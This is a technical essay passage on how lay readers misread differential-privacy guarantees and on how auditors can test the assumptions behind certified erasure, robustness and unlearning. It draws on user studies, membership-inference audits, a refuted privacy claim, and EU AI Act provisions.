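The best evidence on how people read such guarantees also comes from differential privacy, which has two main versions. In the central version, a company holds everyone's true data and adds noise to the statistics it publishes. In the local version, each person's phone adds noise to their data before sending it, so the person doesn't have to trust the company. At the same ε, the local version protects people better.

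Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, tested whether people notice the difference. They asked online workers in the United States to imagine installing a health app that requested 14 pieces of information, half of them sensitive (such as surgery records and drug use) and half not (such as height). For each item, participants could let the app use it only on the phone, let the company's server use it too, or refuse.

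The first experiment analysed data from 465 people in four groups. One group read no special message, another read about the benefits of sharing, and the other two also read a definition of one version of differential privacy.

| What participants read | Refused (per cent) | Phone only (per cent) | Phone and server (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 12.9 | 42.9 | 44.2 |
| Benefits of sharing | 14.3 | 35.5 | 50.2 |
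| Benefits and central privacy | 13.5 | 32.4 | 54.0 |
| Benefits and local privacy | 11.8 | 38.5 | 49.7 |

Neither description of privacy significantly changed how much people shared with the server overall compared with the benefits message alone, but both increased sharing of sensitive items. People who understood the guarantees should have shared at least as much under the local version, but participants shared slightly less under it than under the other.

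The gap between the two versions came partly from the descriptions naming organisations that use each technique. It disappeared when Xiong and colleagues removed those names in a second experiment with 581 people, so some participants had apparently been judging the companies and not the guarantee. Other participants read a new description stressing that the phone adds noise before sending data. They recognised the technique better afterwards, but when the description named no companies, they also chose "phone only" more often for sensitive items. Xiong and colleagues think these participants wrongly concluded that the protection worked only on the phone.

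A third version, tested on 468 people, described the consequence (whether a person's privacy depends on trusting the company) instead of the process. People responded to the stronger guarantee as expected only with this version, when 10.9 per cent refused under the local guarantee and 13.6 per cent under the central one. In a later experiment with 540 people, descriptions that let readers infer the consequences also led to more correct answers about what the techniques do.

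These results probably understate the confusion. Participants read a description of a technique and then had to identify it. Those who got it wrong saw the description again and had a second try at the end. In the first experiment, about a quarter still failed, and Xiong and colleagues left them out of the analysis of sharing. Yet when the researchers asked 278 other people whether the description had been hard to understand, only 13 per cent said yes.

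Smart and colleagues object to counting more sharing as a success, because a description that hides a weak guarantee could also increase sharing. They therefore told participants how much noise the system would add and let them believe that the decision was real. A script would supposedly check which of 200 websites each person had visited in the past year and randomly change some of the answers before sending them to the researchers. No script ran, and participants learned this at the end.

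The noise levels show how hard ε is to explain, because the same system can look useless or excellent depending on which number its owner quotes. If the script changes a quarter of the answers, each answer is three times as likely to be true as false, which gives an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. Over 200 answers this adds up to 220, which is enormous by academic standards. Changing 49 per cent of the answers still gives an ε of 9 for the whole list, although someone who starts from even odds and sees one answer can be only 51 per cent sure that it is true.

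Smart and colleagues found that explanations of the protection had little effect on sharing. They had expected a good explanation to make people share less when the protection was weak, and had feared that industry descriptions would hide the risk. Fewer than 25 per cent of participants changed their minds after reading about the protection. Many had already decided because they trusted or distrusted the researchers, or felt they had nothing to hide. Participants also thought they had understood the explanation well but did poorly on questions about it.

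This appears to conflict with the increase in sharing of sensitive items that Xiong and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in the kind of data, the descriptions and who asked for the data. But participants in the second study believed they were giving away their own browsing history, so it is the better guide to what people do.

### From app users to hospitals

The results apply best to certified unlearning, because a patient who receives a deletion certificate has to interpret the same kind of inequality, with the same ε, as the people in these studies. The patient may well find the certificate clear and still misunderstand it. Stating a consequence, such as "this doesn't protect you from someone who kept the old model", would probably help more than a definition.

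These findings apply less well to erasure and robustness, where the reader is more likely to be an engineer or a hospital's purchasing department. Neither study tested such readers, who may understand the terms better but may also give a guarantee more weight. For example, a hospital may choose one classifier over another because of its certificate, while a person deciding whether to share browsing history can ignore the privacy notice and go by trust.

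People may also underestimate what a guarantee covers. Surprisingly many participants in the study by Smart and colleagues thought that differential privacy protected them only from hackers, when it also limits what the researchers can learn. Cullen and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that operators will believe a robustness certificate covers more attacks than it does. People evidently misunderstand formal guarantees, but these studies don't show that they usually overestimate them.

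## What would auditing the assumptions in deployment require?

A patient who understands a certificate still can't tell whether its conditions hold on the hospital's computers. Somebody has to check them, and the checks differ in who can run them and how long the results stay valid. An asterisk in the table marks an assumption about what somebody outside the system has or does. No test can confirm such an assumption, though a test can sometimes show that relying on it was a mistake.

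| Assumption | Test | Who can run it | What a pass shows | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: the code applies the formula correctly | Compare class averages of the erased fitting records | The hospital, or an auditor with its statistics | The averages match on those records | A refitted eraser |
| Erasure: the labels are right | Have experts relabel a random sample | Anyone with the X-rays | Few errors in the sample | New annotators or labelling rules |
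| Erasure: new patients resemble the fitting records | Attack new patients' erased embeddings with a linear classifier | Anyone with those embeddings and labels | That classifier found little | A new scanner, treatment policy or embedding model |
| Erasure: readers are linear* | Attack with neural networks, within each diagnosis | Anyone with embeddings and labels | Those networks found little | A stronger attack or another data release |
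| Smoothing: the votes are independent and complete | Read the sampling code and recount the logged votes | The supplier, or an auditor with the code | The radius follows from the votes | A change to the sampling code |
| Robustness: the served network is the certified one | Compare weights, precision, libraries and chip | Whoever runs the servers | The certificate covers this set-up | Retraining, a software update or new hardware |
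| Robustness: an attacker stays within the radius* | Measure known disturbances, such as sensor noise | The hospital | Those disturbances fit | A new way to alter images |
| Unlearning: the loss is convex and the inputs are bounded | Read the training code and measure every input | The operator, or an auditor with code and data | The theorem applies to this training run | A new architecture, loss or dataset |
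| Unlearning: the errors fit the noise budget | Add up the logged gradient limits | The operator, or an auditor with the log | The budget has not run out | Another deletion |
| Unlearning: the program follows the proved procedure | Try to tell unlearned models from retrained ones | Anyone who can rerun training | That attack found no violation | A change to the code |
| Unlearning: nobody kept the old weights* | Search the operator's own systems | The operator | No copy turned up there | A leak or a restored backup |

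Patients can run almost none of these checks. The hospitals that receive the embeddings can run attacks on them but can't see the code that produced them.

### Tests that a method cannot fail

A test result supports a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. A linear search for chest tubes in the records used to fit the eraser fails this standard because it always gives an AUROC of 0.5. It can still find software errors, because a score of 0.6 would mean the program had not applied the formula.

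Small samples can have the same effect. Suppose an auditor compares four deleted facts with four matched facts that the model never learned, and counts the pairs in which the deleted fact is still more familiar to the model. Even if deletion had worked perfectly, the deleted fact would be more familiar in all four pairs by chance one time in 16, or 6.25 per cent. An auditor who reports a failure only below the usual 5 per cent threshold can therefore never report a failure. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) discusses this minimum probability and requires that a screen be able to reject a model before a pass counts. Ranking all eight facts together lowers the minimum to one in 70, or about 1.4 per cent. Even then, the paper treats a pass as the absence of detected leftovers, not as proof that the model has forgotten.

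An audit of certified unlearning by Sarmasarkar and colleagues shows how a test can be too weak to refute a certificate. For noisy fine-tuning, the auditor had to guess which three of six batches the operator had trained on and then deleted. The audit's lower limit on ε stayed near zero even when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000. There are only 20 ways to choose three batches from six, so by the paper's formula, perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have shown only that ε was at least about 3.2. So the test could have refuted a claim of ε = 1 but not one of 100,000.

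For methods without a certificate, the auditor guessed among 4,500 single images on CIFAR-100, so much higher limits were possible. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used different tests because certified methods leak too little about one image for the auditor to do better than chance. Still, part of the gap between "near zero" and "above 50" comes from the design of the two tests.

### Why attacks can refute but not confirm

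A guarantee of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability covers every possible observer, so a single observer who does better than it allows refutes it. An observer who fails has shown only that one method of attack fails. The same is true of searches for adversarial examples. In the terms Szász and colleagues use, such a search is complete but not sound, because it passes every safe network and also some unsafe ones. It is complete only if it runs on the deployed program, rather than on a copy with different arithmetic.

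Weak attacks can make a leak look smaller than it is. In the chest X-ray study, He and colleagues used a small validation set to choose between a linear attack and a neural network. On two of the three embedding models, this sometimes picked the weaker attack. The neural network alone reached conditional AUROCs of 0.723 and 0.731 on those two models, compared with the reported 0.671 and 0.648.

To turn an attack into a number, an auditor trains many models. Half of them unlearn a record and the other half never see it, and the auditor tries to tell which are which. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unlearned models that the attack recognises, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models that it wrongly flags. The guarantee requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so

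$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If the attack recognises 50 per cent of unlearned models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If a claim of ε = 1 were true, the attack could recognise at most 2.7 per cent of unlearned models at the same false-positive rate.

The auditor measures both rates on a limited number of models, so the calculation should use the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for proportions, give these limits at 95 per cent confidence:

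| Models on each side | True positives | False positives | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 3.70 |

A hundred models on each side are enough to refute the claim of ε = 1, but 20 are not. Guo and colleagues needed 124 seconds to retrain a final layer on a million photographs, so retraining 200 models at that rate would take about seven hours.

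The choice of measure matters as much as the number of models. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) shows that under a certificate, an attack's two error rates must add up to at least (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 54 per cent for ε = 1. The attack above misses half the unlearned models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, so its error rates add up to 51 per cent, which implies an ε of only about 1.07. With 1,000 models on each side, sampling error could explain the whole difference. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore not reject the claim, although the same data easily refute it at a low false-positive rate.

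Refuting a high claimed value of ε this way requires many models. Even an attack that never makes a mistake needs roughly 3.7 × e^ε models on each side, which is more than 80,000 for ε = 10. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran such a test on very simple models, the lower limit on ε levelled off near 10.2 after 200,000 trials. Guessing many deletions at once avoids this ceiling, because the chance of guessing them all by luck is very small.

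### An audit that refuted a published claim

The clearest example concerns differential privacy, which uses the same inequality to compare models trained with and without one record. Backpropagation clipping is a training method that came with a privacy proof and public code. It classified handwritten digits with 98.9 per cent accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 0.00001, about 30 times better than the state of the art. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested the claim in four steps:

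1. They took a digit image from outside the training set, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They tried 25 candidate images and kept the one that leaked most.
2. They trained about 2,000 further models to choose a threshold. If a model's loss on the altered image fell below 2.64, the attack would conclude that the model had trained on it.
3. They threw those models away and trained 100,000 new ones with the image and 100,000 without it.
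4. They counted how many of each fell below the threshold.

The attack correctly flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrongly flagged 174 of the others. If ε were 0.21, there could be at most about 1.23 true positives for every false positive. After allowing for sampling error, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a chance of error below one in ten billion.

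The cause was a coding mistake. The program limited how strongly each record could influence a training step, then divided that limit by the batch size, 4,096, even though the calculation already included the batch size. It therefore added 4,096 times too little noise. The developers accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier privacy programs with very similar mistakes.

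The full audit took 50 hours on eight graphics processors. A thousand models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 per cent confidence, and this would have taken about eight hours on one processor, by the paper's estimate.

A check that takes much less computation would also have caught the error. If a program correctly limits how much each record contributes, the gradient of a batch can never be longer than the batch size times that limit. Measuring a gradient during training would have shown that the program broke this rule. But only someone who knows which quantity the proof limits and can look inside the program can run this check. If the attack had failed, that would not have confirmed the guarantee, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, because the guarantee covers every possible record and they had tried only a few.

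### What current privacy audits cost

Training hundreds of models is practical for a digit classifier but not for a large language model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) reduced the number to one. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor uses the model to guess each flip. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, each guess has at most a 73 per cent chance of being right. An auditor who guessed 800 of 1,000 canaries correctly would show that ε is at least about 1.25.

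These audits give lower bounds on privacy loss that tend to fall below the true value. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), experiments in the original paper suggested that for some algorithms this gap doesn't close, however many canaries the auditor uses. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports closing it for several algorithms. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets higher bounds by keeping the strength of each canary's signal instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess, but the auditor has to observe training from inside. Other researchers audit finished models without extra training, by comparing training records with similar records the model was not trained on.

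Some published audits overstated their results. An attack gives each model a score, and the auditor sets a threshold for which scores count as a hit. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many auditors try several thresholds on the same data and report the best result. Recalculated without a correction for this choice, these audits contradicted true guarantees up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave lower limits on privacy loss that were 5 to 93 per cent smaller.

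With 100 models on each side, for example, the best of 100 thresholds might give the limit of 1.99 from the table. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of thresholds, which lowers the limit to about 1.2. Tramèr and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their threshold on models they then discarded.

Testing only the finished model may not be enough for a real deployment. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that such tests work poorly on modern privacy software, which chains many different components together. It proposes a "privacy debugger" that developers would use while writing the program, with access to some of the program's internal steps.

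An audit can also reveal that a theorem was applied to the wrong kind of model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested a Newton-type unlearning method on a network with a non-convex loss, although the method's certificate requires a convex one. On CIFAR-100, the lower bound on ε was 142.5 when the deleted images were a random sample and 10 when they came mostly from different classes than the remaining images. Both bounds are too high for a useful guarantee, but the difference between them shows that the result depends heavily on which deletions the auditor tries.

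### What an auditor needs

The auditor needs the theorem with the numbers filled in. An auditor can check "ℓ2 norm, σ = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies, failure probability 0.001", but not "certified robust". For unlearning, these numbers include ε, δ, the noise level, the strength of the penalty on large weights and the assumed limit on each record's gradient.

For erasure, the auditor can check the formula and estimate how much signal remains in new patients using either the fitting data or their class averages, covariances and counts of patients with and without a tube. The hospital can supply these summaries without showing anyone an X-ray. To measure leakage within each diagnosis, the auditor also needs individual embeddings with both labels. He and colleagues advise custodians to report the AUROC of nonlinear attacks for each diagnosis separately, along with the AUROC that the diagnosis alone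 would give.

A network's certificate also has to match the system that serves its predictions, including how that system rounds numbers. The auditor therefore needs to test that system or an identical copy.

Logs matter because a summary can omit failures. Suppose a classifier abstains on 12 of 100 labelled X-rays and certifies a correct answer on 66 of the other 88. Its certified accuracy is 66 per cent, but a supplier who left out the abstentions could report 75 per cent. Hospitals also have reason to record every missing certificate because Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal that certification currently gives an operator.

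For unlearning, the operator has to log every deletion and its error limit. If the error budget is 0.023 and each deletion uses 0.002, the operator can process eleven deletions but has to retrain for the twelfth. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi et al., 2022) proposes a "certificate of unlearning" with enough information, such as source code, for auditors to recreate past removals and recompute the guarantee. But to recreate a removal, an auditor needs the record that the operator was supposed to destroy. Without it, the auditor has to trust the error limit that the operator logged.

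### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in medical devices, employment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention formal proofs, certified radii or values of ε. Instead, the Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

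Providers don't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the postponement to 2027 was that the technical standards weren't ready.

Regulators will have much of the access that an auditor needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, market surveillance authorities get full access to a provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. When a condition can be checked only in the code, as with the mistake in backpropagation clipping, authorities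 should read the code first, because that takes less work than attacking the model. The article does not give these powers to patients or to hospitals that buy a system.

The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, which fits the arithmetic conditions fairly well. But the recital exempts changes that a system makes by learning after release, as long as the provider planned them and the original assessment covered them. A planned update can therefore invalidate every robustness certificate issued for a classifier's old weights while the classifier remains legally compliant.

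Voluntary standards deal more directly with the mathematics. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust, but it doesn't help with erasure or unlearning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) as guidance with shared terminology, a taxonomy of attacks and a discussion of the limits of existing defences. An auditor could use the taxonomy to check which attacks a supplier's threat model leaves out.

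### Would the AI companies' outside evaluators cover this?

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

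Evaluators with access like an employee's might be able to read training code, compare a served model with the one researchers tested, and inspect deletion logs, if they chose to. Each of OpenAI's assessors could run these checks only if their agreed scope included them. Both companies can redact some information from published reports. If they redacted the noise level or the gradient limit behind a privacy guarantee, readers could not recalculate ε.

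For models of this size, an audit that needs hundreds of training runs isn't feasible. A one-run audit would be possible, but the evaluators would have to insert their canaries before training began. None of this access would extend to a hospital's system if the hospital fits its own eraser to embeddings from a downloaded model. The hospital would need its own auditor because it holds the fitting data and controls the servers.

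### Would testing alone do as well?

A hospital could hire skilled attackers and publish how often they succeed, instead of relying on theorems. Attacks exposed many of the failures, and in some cases they are the better use of money. A recipient of the hospital's embeddings can easily train a neural network, which the LEACE theorem doesn't cover, so patients would learn more from the success rate of attacks within each diagnosis than from the theorem. The same is true of an unlearning method whose proved ε is in the thousands.

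Testing is a poor substitute for a proof when the proof covers the attackers that matter. Mercuri and colleagues consider test results a helpful addition to a certificate of unlearning, but not enough on their own when privacy is at stake. A proof of differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but training a model to meet that guarantee can lower its accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) cites a best accuracy of only 60 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of about 1, compared with over 99 per cent without privacy.

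A model trained with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, may not be much more private than its ε suggests, even if its certificate is weak. The same paper reports that in many threat models, attacks get within about 30 per cent of the proved ε. Some of those attackers have unusual powers, such as choosing a record's gradients, so an ordinary attacker may learn less. But an engineer who relied on that would be adding another assumption that no test can confirm.

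A theorem also reduces the work of testing because it lists the conditions that must hold. Comparing class averages takes one pass through the data, and measuring a gradient takes one training step, while the unlearning audit with six batches needed about 1,100 rounds of training and deletion for each setting. A hospital with a small budget should therefore check the listed conditions before it runs attacks, and aim the attacks at the assumptions marked with an asterisk. If the attacks succeed, the hospital can restrict who receives the embeddings, which doesn't depend on any theorem about them.
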